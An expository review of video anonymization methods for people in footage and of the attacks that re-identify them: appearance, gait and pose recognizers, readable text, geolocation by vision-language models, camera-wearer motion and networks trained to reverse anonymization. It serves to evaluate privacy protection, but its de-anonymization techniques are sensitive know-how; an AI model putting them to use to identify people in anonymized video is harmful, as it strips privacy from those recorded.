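A search can succeed even when the average similarity is low, because the correct clip only has to score slightly higher than the others. In the MOSAIC evaluation, the average similarity between original and altered faces after DeepPrivacy2's face replacement was 0.05, compared with 0.69 for unaltered footage. More than a fifth of the searches still succeeded.

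### Whole-body methods in the MOSAIC evaluation

Chen and colleagues drew 50 clips from OpenHumanVid, a large collection of third-person footage, and treated each clip as one identity. They took 20 evenly spaced frames from each clip and cropped the people a detector found. They used crops from the first 40% of each original clip as queries and searched a gallery of crops from the last 40% of the anonymized clips. A search succeeded if the top match came from the same clip, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

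The table gives Rank-1 accuracy for three off-the-shelf attackers. The appearance attacker, OSNet, was trained on pedestrian photographs and can use clothing to identify people. The clothes-changing attacker, CSCI, is designed to recognize people even when they change clothes. The face attacker is ArcFace.

| Method | Appearance | Clothes-changing | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
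| DeepPrivacy2, face only | 97.5% | 95.2% | 22.4% |
| Whole-body blur | 78.7% | 85.1% | 68.2% |
| ReGenHuman | 63.8% | 80.8% | 26.3% |
| UniVideo | 50.2% | 67.0% | 53.2% |
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 33.1% | 30.1% | 4.9% |
| MOSAIC | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.9% |
| Grey mask | 6.1% | 8.9% | 4.1% |

The team told UniVideo, a general video editor, to give each person the same invented identity that MOSAIC did. People were much easier to re-identify in UniVideo's output than in MOSAIC's, which suggests that telling an editor to change someone's appearance is not enough to anonymize them.

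Masking scored lowest, but mostly because it kept the detector from finding people. When the detector finds no one in a clip, the clip is dropped from the gallery and every search for it counts as a failure. Only 8 clips remained after masking, so the appearance score could not have exceeded about 17%. The actual score was 6.1%, which means the attacker found the right clip in roughly a third of the searches for those eight, compared with one in eight by guessing. The mask may have missed part of a person in those clips. An attacker who located the grey shapes by their colour could also have used the outlines in all the other clips.

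The team blurred everyone with the same filter, and the appearance attacker still succeeded in more than three quarters of its searches. A fixed filter hides less of a large figure than of a small one. In *Low-Latency Video Anonymization for Crowd Anomaly Detection*, Asres, Jiao and Omlin (2024) therefore scaled the filter to each person's size. They tested this on pedestrian photographs, anonymizing both the queries and the gallery. Rank-1 accuracy was 94.2% on the originals and 59.6% with a fixed blur. Scaled blur lowered it to 25–37%, depending on the settings, and scaled pixelation to 8–13%. Masking lowered it to 4.8%. Some of the remaining recognition came from belongings, since also masking bags, umbrellas, phones and similar objects reduced mAP from 1.5% to 0.6%.

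With fifty clips, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for MOSAIC's appearance score runs from 14.8% to 35.2%, and the one for whole-body DeepPrivacy2 from 22.7% to 44.1%, so their scores against this attacker are not clearly different. ReGenHuman's interval, from 52.1% to 74.6%, lies above both. The difference between MOSAIC and DeepPrivacy2 was larger with a second appearance network, TransReID, at 17.9% for MOSAIC and 33.4% for DeepPrivacy2.

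The choice of attacker can reverse the ranking. The team also ran a version of OSNet trained on general object recognition but not on re-identification. It found the right clip in 36.8% of searches after blurring and 57.4% after whole-body DeepPrivacy2, so blurring looked much safer. For the version trained on re-identification, the figures were 78.7% and 33.1%. A builder who had tested only with the general network would have picked the wrong method. MOSAIC did worst against a gait recognizer, which was not one of the three main attackers and succeeded in 42.6% of searches.

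### Searching at a different moment

Many earlier evaluations used only the easier search, in which query and gallery come from the same moments. Chen and colleagues ran the appearance attack both ways, on the OpenHumanVid clips and on 49 clips from camera glasses in Vienna's Belvedere Museum:

| Method | Museum, same moments | Museum, different moments | OpenHumanVid, same moments | OpenHumanVid, different moments |
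|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 29.4% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Whole-body blur | 68.7% | 23.7% | 78.9% | 78.7% |
| ReGenHuman | 23.2% | 12.6% | 70.5% | 63.8% |
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 20.5% | 6.6% | 36.3% | 33.1% |
| MOSAIC | 22.5% | 12.2% | 25.9% | 24.5% |

On the museum footage, blurring lowers the re-identification score from 100% to 68.7% when the test compares images from the same moment. When the images come from different moments, the score drops from 29.4% to 23.7%, and the margins of error overlap. Most of the apparent benefit in the same-moment test came from disrupting matches between nearly identical pictures.

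The museum search is hard for reasons that have little to do with privacy. The clips come from two continuous recordings in one building, so the rooms look alike and the view changes whenever the wearer turns. A visitor could also appear in two clips, and finding her in the other one would count as an error. The OpenHumanVid scores hardly change between the two tests, probably because the person, clothes and room change little during a clip. The search at a different moment still stays within one recording, so it does not show how easily someone could find the factory worker in footage from another day.

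The museum's face scores are also misleading. ArcFace found the right clip in 17.0% of searches after MOSAIC and 16.3% after masking, compared with 26.2% for the originals. It was probably matching painted faces, which MOSAIC is designed to leave unchanged. When the team turned off the check that protects artworks, the generator replaced painted people too, and MOSAIC's score fell to 7.8%.

### ReGenHuman's own test

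Sun and colleagues tested ReGenHuman on CCVID, a benchmark in which the same people appear in different outfits. They anonymized 500 tracklets, short sequences that each follow one person, and used them to search the full gallery of unaltered footage. This simulated an attacker who has an anonymized video and reference footage of possible matches. The recognition system was CSCI-V, a video version of the clothes-changing attacker in the MOSAIC evaluation.

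In the standard setting clothing can help the search. In the clothes-changing setting the right match wears something else. The Rank-1 scores were:

| Method | Standard | Clothes-changing |
|---|---|---|
| EgoBlur (face only) | 100.0% | 86.6% |
| Pixelation | 100.0% | 84.8% |
| FADM | 96.2% | 86.4% |
| DeepPrivacy2, face only | 79.1% | 69.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 7.0% | 29.0% |
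| Blackout | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| ReGenHuman (StructHuman) | 3.2% | 1.4% |

FADM, an earlier method that edits each frame with a diffusion model starting from the original image, changed people so little that the attacker nearly always found them. Pixelation also did badly, probably because it always uses a grid of 30 by 30 cells. If the tracklets are tight crops around one person, as is usual in re-identification, most of those cells fall on the person and preserve a lot of detail.

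ReGenHuman prevented re-identification better than painting people black, and the team describes its result as near chance. In their view, it did better because a realistic new person misleads the attacker, while a black shape only gives the attacker less information.

The standard scores suggest a second explanation. ReGenHuman's Rank-5, the share of searches with the right person among the top five matches, was exactly 3.2%, the same as its Rank-1. Even with a randomly ordered gallery, the top five matches should include the right person clearly more often than the top match alone. For blackout, the score rose from 7.6% at Rank-1 to 18.4% at Rank-5. ReGenHuman's score could be flat because CSCI-V returned nearly the same few people for every generated clip, perhaps because generated video looks unlike anything in its training data. If so, the attack failed because the material was unfamiliar,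 and the test reveals little about how much identity remains in the video.

### Why the two teams disagree

The clothes-changing attacker found the right person in 1.4% of searches in one team's test of ReGenHuman and in 80.8% in the other team's. Neither team ran the other's test, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference between the tests explains.

The recordings differ most. In the MOSAIC evaluation, query and gallery come from the same clip, so the person wears the same clothes in the same room and light. CSCI learned to ignore clothing, but in this test nobody changed any. In CCVID's clothes-changing setting, the attacker has to connect two separate recordings. The museum results of Chen and colleagues confirm that footage matters a great deal. With the same attacker and the same direction of search, ReGenHuman's appearance score was 63.8% on OpenHumanVid and 12.6% in the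 museum, almost the same as MOSAIC's 12.2%. Its clothes-changing score there was 33.2%, however, while the original footage scored 33.1%. Against that attacker, regenerating the whole person gave no measurable protection. (ReGenHuman stopped with an error on frames without people, so its museum scores cover only 37 of the 49 clips.)

Shared clothing can't be the whole explanation, since ReGenHuman also scored only 3.2% in CCVID's standard setting.

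Gallery size probably explains little, although a larger gallery contains more possible wrong matches and the MOSAIC evaluation's gallery had fewer than 50 clips. When EgoBlur had hidden only faces, the attacker still identified 86.6% of the people in the CCVID gallery, so that gallery was not too large for re-identification when enough of the person remained visible.

Chen and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction from Sun and colleagues, looking for an original person among anonymized ones rather than an anonymized person among originals. With one feature list per clip, both searches use the same table of similarities. If the rows are originals and the columns are anonymized clips, Chen and colleagues' search picks the highest number in each row, and Sun and colleagues' search picks the highest in each column. The results can differ considerably when a few clips resemble all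 the others, which the flat Rank-5 score might indicate is the case here. Nobody has tested this by reversing the search on the same clips.

The background inside the crops could help the attacker on OpenHumanVid, because each clip has its own setting. But it doesn't explain why ReGenHuman scored so much higher than MOSAIC there, since the two methods that preserved the background better had much lower re-identification scores. On a scale where 1 means an identical picture, the scene outside the people scored 0.939 after ReGenHuman, 0.951 after MOSAIC and 0.973 after DeepPrivacy2. Background may still have raised all the scores in that test, and no experiment isolates its effect. When the team made MOSAIC's generator ignore the video it normally receives as context, the museum score fell to 1.6%, about chance, but this removed the guidance from both the scene and the people's outlines.

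Captions are the only explanation anyone has tested separately, and only with MOSAIC. On the museum footage, the team compared three prompts: the usual invented identity, a neutral request for "a photorealistic person with an unspecified identity", and a factual description of the real person.

| Prompt | OSNet (appearance) | TransReID (appearance) | CSCI (clothes-changing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | 12.2% | 11.8% | 16.4% |
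| Neutral | 12.6% | 13.9% | 21.0% |
| Factual | 13.5% | 17.5% | 24.4% |

All three attackers did best with the factual prompt. Its advantage over the invented identity was clear for TransReID (interval 1.7 to 10.0 percentage points) and CSCI (0.8 to 15.1), but too small to distinguish from noise for OSNet. The differences between the neutral prompt and the invented identity were too small to distinguish from noise for all three. Showing the generator the real people's pixels had a larger effect than any wording, raising the three scores by 11 to 13 points.

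In a related experiment on the OpenHumanVid clips, where the disagreement arose, the team gave MOSAIC's generator only a general caption of the scene, with no invented identity. The appearance score rose from 24.5% to 32.4% and the clothes-changing score from 19.5% to 38.8%. ReGenHuman uses the same underlying generator, so its captions probably account for part of its high scores. But 38.8% is less than half of ReGenHuman's 80.8%. The rest could come from ReGenHuman's more detailed captions, its stick figures, which record body proportions, or its additional training. None of the re-identification tests varied these factors.

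Each team tested its own product against competitors and found that its own method offered the best combination of privacy and usefulness. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but each team chose the footage, the attackers and the settings for its rival's software. Until someone runs both generators through both tests, a builder should treat the two scores as measures of different things. ReGenHuman hid people well from a search of other recordings, though this was tested on only one collection. It hid them badly from an attacker with footage from the same occasion, which is a realistic threat for video collected from the web because the original may still be online.

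### Avatars in an eleven-method benchmark

None of these searches included avatars. Abdulaziz and colleagues included them in their 2025 benchmark of 11 methods, but tested attribute detection instead of search. They trained a classifier on unaltered images to detect 18 attributes, such as face, hair colour, race, disability and medical scrubs, and then ran it on anonymized images. The privacy score is the classifier's average precision for each attribute, averaged over all 18, so a lower score means better privacy.

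| Methods | Attribute score |
|---|---|
| Low resolution with upscaling, and two learned filters for the whole image | 0.50–0.55 |
| Masking, blurring or encrypting people | 0.55–0.59 |
| 2D avatars, 3D avatars, pixelation and embossing | 0.59–0.65 |
| Synthetic humans | 0.64 |

Synthetic humans scored about the same as unaltered images, but the authors still consider them strong protection because the attributes belong to invented people.

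The score is also insensitive to some real changes. Masking people by painting over them completely lowered the classifier's score for "face" by only 5.5%, although no face remained in the masked area. The classifier can use the rest of the picture, for instance by predicting medical scrubs when it detects a hospital bed. Avatars lowered the face score by less than 3%. They lowered the score for formal clothing by 45% to 50%, compared with 55% for masking, so by this measure they hide clothing reasonably well.

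To correct for the treatment of synthetic humans, Abdulaziz and colleagues suggest also considering a score they call robustness. For this score, they count the people whom a detector finds in the same place before and after anonymization and who still look similar in structure. Working back from the paper's weighted totals gives about 0.8 for 2D avatars and 0.2 for 3D avatars, where 1 is best. Synthetic humans get 0, the lowest of the 11, so the correction also puts them last. A low score can mean that the method missed people or that the new figures resemble the old ones in structure, but it does not show whether anyone could find the original person.

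## Identification from gait and from the surroundings

The searches described so far mostly compared how people look. A gait recognizer compares outlines or joint positions over time instead of colour and texture, so it can identify a person even after an anonymization method has replaced every visible pixel of them.

### How a gait recognizer works

One kind of recognizer uses outlines. Software marks the person in each frame, paints the inside white and the outside black, and scales the shape to a standard height so that distance from the camera doesn't matter. A network turns each outline s into features, and the recognizer merges all the frames into one feature vector for the clip. GaitBase, the recognizer that both Chen and colleagues and Bharadwaj and colleagues used, keeps the highest value that each feature k reaches in any frame t:

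f_k = max over t of φ_k(s_t)

The attacker then compares these vectors in the same way as appearance features. Shuffling the frames would not change the maximum, so GaitBase's output depends on a person's outlines but not on their order. Build, posture and hair shape all affect the outlines, so a "gait" score partly measures body shape.

The other kind of recognizer learns from how a person's joints move. A pose network estimates the positions of the shoulders, knees, ankles and other points in every frame, and the recognizer receives those positions instead of the person's pixels. Replacing the pixels therefore makes no difference unless it also changes the estimated positions.

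Methods that copy pose therefore also copy gait. If a generator puts the invented woman's knees where the real woman's knees were in all 900 frames, a pose network finds nearly the same joint positions in both videos. DeepPrivacy2 uses a body map to keep the joints in place, and StablePrivacy and ReGenHuman use stick figures for the same purpose. MOSAIC still has to fit the new person to the original person's outline.

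### Gait scores on short clips and on pedestrians

For the gait test in the MOSAIC evaluation, Chen and colleagues extracted the outline of the largest person in 40 frames of each OpenHumanVid clip. They used the first half of each original clip to search the second halves of the anonymized clips. They also ran an easier search that used the same frames from the original and anonymized clips. The table gives Rank-1 accuracy.

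| Method | Different halves | Same frames | Clips in the gallery (different halves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.0% | 100% | 49 |
| DeepPrivacy2, face only | 76.6% | 93.9% | 49 |
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 74.5% | 83.7% | 50 |
| UniVideo | 72.3% | 87.8% | 49 |
| ReGenHuman | 70.2% | 85.7% | 47 |
| Whole-body blur | 61.7% | 77.6% | 47 |
| MOSAIC | 42.6% | 67.3% | 48 |
| Grey mask | 21.3% | 32.7% | 23 |

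Replacing the whole body with DeepPrivacy2 hid gait only slightly better than replacing just the face, although it cut the appearance score from 95% to 33%. The percentages are consistent with 47 searches, which would make the margin of error about 13 points either way. DeepPrivacy2, UniVideo and ReGenHuman are therefore indistinguishable in this test, and it isn't certain that any of them hides gait at all.

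MOSAIC clearly hides some of a person's gait, but it also changes their pose. On a scale where 1 means identical joint positions, the people in its output scored 0.535 against the originals, compared with 0.878 for ReGenHuman and 0.883 for whole-body DeepPrivacy2. Chen and colleagues describe recognizable gait as a drawback of preserving motion, and MOSAIC's gait score is probably lower partly because it preserves motion less well.

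Failed detection again explains much of masking's low score. Only 23 masked clips yielded enough usable outlines, so at most 23 of the 47 searches could succeed, and 10 did.

Short clips distort these figures in opposite ways. Most of the clips last only a few seconds, so half of one may contain only a step or two, if the person walks at all, which leaves a gait recognizer little walking to analyze. But both halves of a clip show the same clothes, camera angle and activity, which makes the outlines easy to match.

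A small gallery raises the scores. Suppose each wrong person has a 1% chance of resembling the query more than the right person does. If these chances are independent, the right person comes first with probability

0.99^(N − 1)

If a model compares the right person with each other person in the gallery, and each comparison is independent and correct 99% of the time, its chance of identifying the right person is 61% with 50 people in the gallery and 0.2% with 600. Real scores fall less steeply because some people are easy to tell apart from everyone else, but a score from 50 clips still doesn't predict accuracy on a large collection.

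The museum footage is even less useful for comparing the methods. When the search and reference clips contained the same frames, the recognizer scored 100% on the originals and 89.8% after MOSAIC. When the clips came from different halves of the footage, it scored 18.8% on the originals (nine of 48 searches) and between 12.5% and 22.9% on the other methods, so the test can't distinguish the methods here. Visitors standing in front of paintings show little gait, and the camera moves with its wearer's head.

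Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a harder test on MARS, a collection of short pedestrian videos from several cameras. They searched the whole test set with GaitBase, using one version trained on the gait collection GREW and another trained on Gait3D. The Rank-1 scores were:

| Searched with | GREW version | Gait3D version |
|---|---|---|
| Original video | 24.7% | 22.4% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 15.0% | 13.6% |
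| StablePrivacy | 13.0% | 12.8% |

On MARS, StablePrivacy roughly halved the recognizer's score, from 24.7% on unaltered video to 13%. DeepPrivacy2 did nearly as well, leaving about 60% of the original score, compared with 90% on OpenHumanVid, where the attacker had another part of the same clip. Even so, 13% is far above chance in a gallery of several hundred people. The recognizer's score was also low on unaltered video, as it had not been trained on MARS, so a better one could well score higher on the anonymized clips too.

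### Anonymized workers on a ceiling camera

*Privacy Beyond the Face* (2025), a study from Ravensburg-Weingarten University, tested gait in conditions closer to the factory clip. Ten volunteers walked past a camera mounted 2.8 metres high and tilted downwards, like a typical surveillance camera. They walked normally, carried light and heavy objects, changed clothes and crossed a cluttered room, and their walking direction varied in steps of 18 degrees. The researchers anonymized the footage with DeepPrivacy2, estimated 17 joints in each frame of the original and anonymized videos, and trained a joint-based recognizer on each version.

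DeepPrivacy2 did move the estimated joints. The points on the head shifted by less than 5 pixels on average, the hips, knees and ankles by five to nine, and the most displaced joints by up to about 13. But the shifts were mostly consistent from frame to frame. A constant shift c changes where a joint is without changing how it moves:

(p_t + c) − (p_{t−1} + c) = p_t − p_{t−1}

Recognition still worked after anonymization. For people absent from the training data, accuracy was between 83% and 95% across all combinations of original and anonymized video. A recognizer trained on joints from original video lost only 2 to 6 percentage points when tested on joints from anonymized video. Carrying an object reduced accuracy more than changing clothes did, and scene changes in general had a larger effect than anonymization.

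The percentages mean little outside this experiment. The researchers set up the network for seven training identities, which leaves three new people to tell apart, so a random guess would be right about a third of the time. They kept only the longest run of frames in which the pose network found the person in both versions, so the test excludes the frames where anonymization interfered most with pose detection. The small difference in scores between original and anonymized video is better evidence than the high scores, because both versions had the same three people and the same frames.

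People who know the workers in a video may recognize them by gait, posture or the way they interact, even after visual anonymization. Industrial partners raised this concern in *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (2025), which describes three case studies in manufacturing. The study does not report how often such recognition happens.

### What in a movement identifies someone

People can recognize one another from very little movement. In a 1977 experiment summarized in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023), James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski showed participants only eight moving points attached to a walker's body. Participants picked out their friends from a group of six 38% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing.

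In *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022) measured which parts of a walk a computer needs to identify someone. They used recordings of 57 people, with 62 body markers and 20 strides per person. They removed one kind of information at a time, retrained the recognizer on what was left, and tested it on other strides by the same people. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time.

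| What the recognizer received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs only | 100% |
| Everything except the legs | 97% |
| Head only | Just under 60% |
| The first pose of the stride, with no movement | 94% |
| The average pose of the stride | 91% |
| Only the changes from one pose to the next | No loss |

The same identifying information is present in many parts of a person's body and movement, so removing it from one achieves little. The legs alone are enough to identify everyone, and the rest of the body alone is almost enough. People can also be identified from their body proportions without movement, or from their movement with the fixed pose subtracted. Even keeping only each marker's small deviations from its smooth path usually didn't reduce accuracy.

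Marker data is far more exact than joints estimated from video, and small differences in marker placement may have helped the recognizer, particularly with a single still pose. Footage from a factory ceiling camera would not reproduce these percentages. The redundancy is still a problem for anonymization, because disguising the woman's walk leaves her posture and arm movements unchanged.

Virtual-reality equipment tracks only the head and hands, but that is enough to identify people in a much larger group. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites a virtual-reality study that identified 55,541 users with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of motion. The half-minute factory clip also shows the woman's head and hands, though less precisely and for less time.

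Facial movement can also identify people, as Hanisch (2026) found from recordings collected for the doctoral thesis *Building and Evaluating Anonymizations for Human Motions*. This matters for face swapping, which copies the original expression onto the new face. Nobody has shown how much of the identifying movement a swapped face retains.

### Changing the motion without spoiling the action

If copied motion identifies people, the obvious remedy is to change the motion. Researchers have tried this mostly on skeletons, which are lists of joint positions without images.

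Carr and colleagues add a learned correction to each frame. With s_t as the original skeleton, δ_t as the correction and β as its strength, the released skeleton is

ŝ_t = s_t + βδ_t

One anonymization method adds a correction trained to make the person harder to recognize while keeping the action recognizable. The correction depends on all the frames so far, so it can respond to how someone moves as well as to the current pose. An earlier method by Moon and colleagues also adds a correction but works on each frame separately. A third approach, motion retargeting, transfers the movement to another person's skeleton, which replaces the original body proportions.

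Carr and colleagues compared all three methods on recordings of 40 people performing everyday actions. For each method, they trained one new network to recognize the action from the altered skeletons and another to recognize the person. Random guessing would identify the person 2.5% of the time.

| Skeletons | Action recognized | Person recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| Moon and colleagues' correction | 88.7% | 69.4% |
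| MIRAGE | 83.9% | 43.4% |
| Retargeting (DisentangledTMR) | 55.4% | 12.2% |

MIRAGE reduced identification by 32 percentage points and action recognition by about five. Retargeting hid people's identities much better but lost more than a third of the action recognition. It also requires a second person's skeleton and the complete clip. No method in this comparison came close to both hiding identity and preserving the action. A stronger recognizer trained on MIRAGE's output identified the person in 49.3% of clips, and Carr and colleagues state that their method "does not anonymize".

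Much of the privacy that MIRAGE appears to provide disappears once the attacker trains on the altered skeletons. When the identification and action recognition networks are trained only on unaltered skeletons, identification drops to 10.4%, but action recognition also drops, to 37.0%. The altered skeletons are unfamiliar to both networks.

In the altered skeletons pictured in *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024), the two methods with the lowest privacy risk produced figures that no longer looked human and jumped between frames. A plain retargeting method turned a woman crossing her hands into a convincing male figure, but the figure still moved like her. With PMR, a version trained to remove identity, the figure no longer moved like her and still appeared to cross its hands. However, an action classifier trained on unaltered skeletons recognized only 2.4%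 of the actions in PMR's output, so existing software can fail to recognize actions that are clear to a person.

Hanisch, Todt and Strufe (2026), in *Pantomime*, tried to keep motion natural by adding noise in a different place. They first fit a standard body model to the recording. A network that has learned what human movement looks like then compresses each pose into a short code z_t, they add noise to the code, and the network turns it back into a pose:

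a_t = z_t + γp

Here p is random and γ sets the strength. The result is a plausible pose near the original, whereas noise added directly to the joints could bend a knee the wrong way. They expected the method to work best with the same p for the whole recording. Consecutive poses are nearly identical, so if the noise changed every frame, an attacker could separate it from the movement.

Pantomime reduced identification to 10% in groups of 50 to 57 people while keeping the motion natural, against an attacker who trained on the altered data. The team had set 10% as the target, so they increased the noise until the recognizer's score fell to that level, then judged how useful the data still was. They also discarded the body shape, the direction the person faced and the path through the room, because they assumed the person would choose a new digital body. Discarding the path would remove part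 of the action in the factory clip, which includes the path to the shelf.

*Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) trains an anonymizer for virtual reality against two networks at once. One tests whether the action stays the same, and the other tests whether the user still seems to be the same person. A developer can give more weight to the first, but the motion then stays closer to the original. Hanisch, Todt and Strufe consider the method effective but note that it needs a large training set and works only for the application it was trained on.

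None of these tests shows that altered motion would suit a robot developer. "Action recognized" usually means that a classifier picked the right label from a list. A network could label a clip "inserting a cable" even if the hand stopped two centimetres short of the socket. To use altered motion in a video, a generator would have to redraw the cable so that it met the hand. A builder who changed only the walk to the shelf and left the arms alone might not hide the person's identity, because Hanisch and Muschter's team could still identify 97% of strides without the legs.

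### Rooms, readable text and companions

Even if the woman moved like somebody else, the screen behind her would still show the plant and the shift. To measure how much text survives anonymization, Sun and colleagues detected text in the original and altered versions of 1,000 clips and matched each original piece to the most similar altered one. They scored each match based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. Turning "BENCH 3" into "BENCH 8" takes one change in seven characters, for a similarity of about 0.86.

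| Method | Text similarity |
|---|---|
| EgoBlur (face only) | 0.93 |
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 0.74 |
| Blackout | 0.73 |
| ReGenHuman, background kept (StructHuman) | 0.36 |
| ReGenHuman, background replaced (StructAll) | 0.08 |

Painting people black removes whatever is printed on their clothes and badges but leaves walls and screens unchanged. StructHuman also receives the original background, but its text score is half that of black painting, presumably because the generator redraws the entire frame and garbles small print. A better generator would copy the text on screens more faithfully under StructHuman, but not under StructAll, whose depth map contains no writing.

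An average of 0.36 could mean that all the text is badly garbled or that about a third of it is perfectly readable. The difference matters for privacy because one readable badge would be enough to identify someone, so a builder who relies on StructHuman would have to check each clip for names. Replacing the background removes the text but keeps the geometry of the room, so a colleague might still recognize the arrangement of the benches.

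Preserving the scene normally counts as a success, but it also preserves clues to people's identities. MOSAIC's scene score on the museum footage was 0.927 out of 1, and a visitor to the Belvedere could recognize the rooms. In the experiment where the generator ignored the original video, the score fell to 0.519 and the people no longer matched the original poses.

Clues that are weak on their own can identify someone in combination. Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers, and a gait search narrows an anonymized clip to 20 of them, including the right one. The screen shows a shift that 50 people worked. If gait and shifts are unrelated, the expected number of wrong candidates who worked that shift is

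19 × 49/999 ≈ 0.9

The attacker has narrowed the candidates to the woman and about one other person. If the clip also shows which bench she uses, the attacker may be able to identify her.

Companions can also help identify a masked person. Two colleagues at the next bench may be easier to recognize than she is, and anyone who knows who usually works beside them can guess who she is. If the mask misses one of the three, all three become easier to identify. Footage from several cameras increases the risk. Amar et al. (2026) warn that an attacker can combine motion and behaviour from different viewpoints to identify someone, and argue that anonymization has to be consistent across all views.

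Concern about recognition without a visible face goes back to at least 2016, when Seong Joon Oh and colleagues published *Faceless Person Recognition*, a paper on photographs in social media that Chen and colleagues cite. No test has measured how much rooms, text and companions each help in searching for people in anonymized video.

### Finding out where a video was filmed

A vision-language model can often use buildings, plants, signs and road markings to work out where a picture was taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 such models on four sets of images. The models located 61% of the pictures that resembled social-media posts but did poorly on generic street scenes. People tend to photograph distinctive places, whereas a random stretch of road may look like many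 others.

*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models located images more accurately when given results from Street View and Google Lens. It also describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 located privacy-sensitive pictures much more accurately than people without special training. The researchers who ran that test built a tool that gives the model contextual clues, which further improved its predictions.

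*AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) tested how accurately models could locate Korean street views with no caption, with a neutral description, and with a caption that revealed more about the place. Revealing captions raised accuracy substantially, and the kind of input affected accuracy more than the model's size or design did. Video datasets often come with detailed captions, so a builder who replaces every person and the entire background could still give the location away in the text.

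These experiments used still pictures and models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do. A video also has many frames, and one of them may show a street sign that isn't visible in the others. An indoor clip like the one from the factory has fewer geographic clues, so a model would depend more on the screen, the language of the notices and any logo on the machines.

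A location helps identify someone only if it narrows down who could be there. A busy square barely does this, but a private kitchen narrows the candidates to one household, even if the person's face has been replaced.

### The person wearing the camera

Much of the video that interests robot developers comes from head-mounted cameras, because these show the hands as the worker sees them. The worker's face and body are mostly out of the picture, but each step shakes the camera.

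*An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity* (2014) showed how to identify people wearing cameras from the motion in their footage. The method measures how far 50 points in each frame move by the next frame. Over about four seconds, or a few steps, these movements form a set of curves that reflect the rhythm and bounce of the wearer's walk. A neural network learns which curves belong to whom. The researchers tested the method on a public dataset of six people and on 32 people they recorded. They also recorded two people with the same camera and one of them with a second camera, which helps separate the effects of the wearer's walk from those of the camera.

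Camera wearers can sometimes be identified even when they aren't walking. According to the survey *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023), Thapar and colleagues identified wearers from their hand movements across various activities. Other researchers matched wearers to people in overhead camera footage, or used head movement to find the wearer in other videos recorded at the same time. That last attack would suit a factory, where a ceiling camera may record a worker wearing a head camera.

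None of the methods for replacing people addresses this, because they alter the people in view and leave the camera's movement unchanged. MOSAIC prompts the generator to preserve the viewpoint. Hanisch, Todt and Strufe describe one countermeasure, by Thapar and Arora, which estimates how the camera rotates and adds the rotations from another video. This changes the rhythm of the wearer's head movements but not their hands, which developers usually want to keep.

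## Attackers who adapt to the anonymization

Suppose a program cuts a photograph of a face into 49 square blocks and shuffles them the same way every time. A standard face recognizer fails on the result because it was trained on faces with the eyes above the mouth, so a test with that recognizer would suggest excellent privacy, even though every pixel of the face is still there. Hanisch uses this kind of shuffling to show why a low score against an off-the-shelf attacker can mislead. The score falls when anonymization removes identity, but also when it only makes the picture unlike the recognizer's training data.

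An attacker who notices the shuffling can undo it by comparing the original and shuffled versions of a single photograph, which shows where each block went. Guessing the arrangement is impractical because 49 blocks can be arranged in about 6 × 10⁶² ways.

Less artificial methods have the same weakness. MIRAGE, a skeleton anonymizer, lost much of its apparent privacy protection once the recognizer had trained on altered skeletons.

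### What each attacker has

Newton, Sweeney and Malin, who proposed k-Same in 2005, distinguished two kinds of attack. In "naive" recognition, the attacker uses an ordinary recognizer as if the pictures were unaltered. In "parrot" recognition, the attacker trains the recognizer on anonymized pictures, so it can pick up whatever cues the method leaves. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2024) studied a third kind, in which the attacker has pairs of original and anonymized images and uses them to learn how to reverse the anonymization.

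| Attacker | What the attacker needs | Where it could come from for a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | A recognizer and pictures of possible matches | Public software and social media |
| Trained on anonymized data | Anonymized recordings, labelled by person | Labels in the dataset, or the attacker's own use of the tool |
| Holding pairs | Original and anonymized versions of the same images | The attacker's own use of the tool, or originals that are still online |

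Pairs of original and anonymized images don't have to show anyone in the dataset, so they are easier to get than they seem. Todt and colleagues give the example of a social media site that anonymizes bystanders in uploaded pictures. An attacker can upload a large collection of ordinary face photographs and download the anonymized versions to get a pair for each photograph.

To attack a published dataset, someone needs the anonymization tool, and researchers often release theirs. Bharadwaj and colleagues have published StablePrivacy's code. MOSAIC combines existing models without further training, and Chen and colleagues could test ReGenHuman because its trained weights were available. At two to three minutes per clip, making 10,000 ReGenHuman pairs would take roughly 400 hours on one graphics card, or less than a day on twenty, which is within reach of a small company.

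Keeping the anonymization tool private makes this harder. But if the videos came from the web, an attacker may find some of the originals by searching for their backgrounds, which most methods preserve.

### Reversing fifteen face anonymizations

Todt and colleagues tested 15 ways of anonymizing face photographs, from a black bar over the eyes to computer-generated faces. They used pictures of 4,800 celebrities, 4,500 to train the attack and 300 to test it. They trained a network on pairs of clear and anonymized photographs to turn an anonymized face back into a clear one. Ordinary face recognizers then compared each restored face with other photographs of the 300 people, where a random guess would be right 0.3% of the time.

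The attack at least partly reversed 11 of the 15 methods. The recognizers identified an average of 49.2% of the restored faces across all 15.

The team distinguishes two ways in which a network can reverse an anonymization:

- **Reconstruction** fills in missing information from what is left. If a black bar covers the eyes, the network draws plausible ones based on the rest of the face. The result always differs a little from the original.
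- **Inversion** undoes the operation itself, as in putting shuffled blocks back in order. It can restore the picture perfectly.

To separate the two, the team removed the only layer in their network that could move information across the whole image. The network could then no longer unshuffle the blocks, although recognition came close to the level for untouched photographs when the layer was in place.

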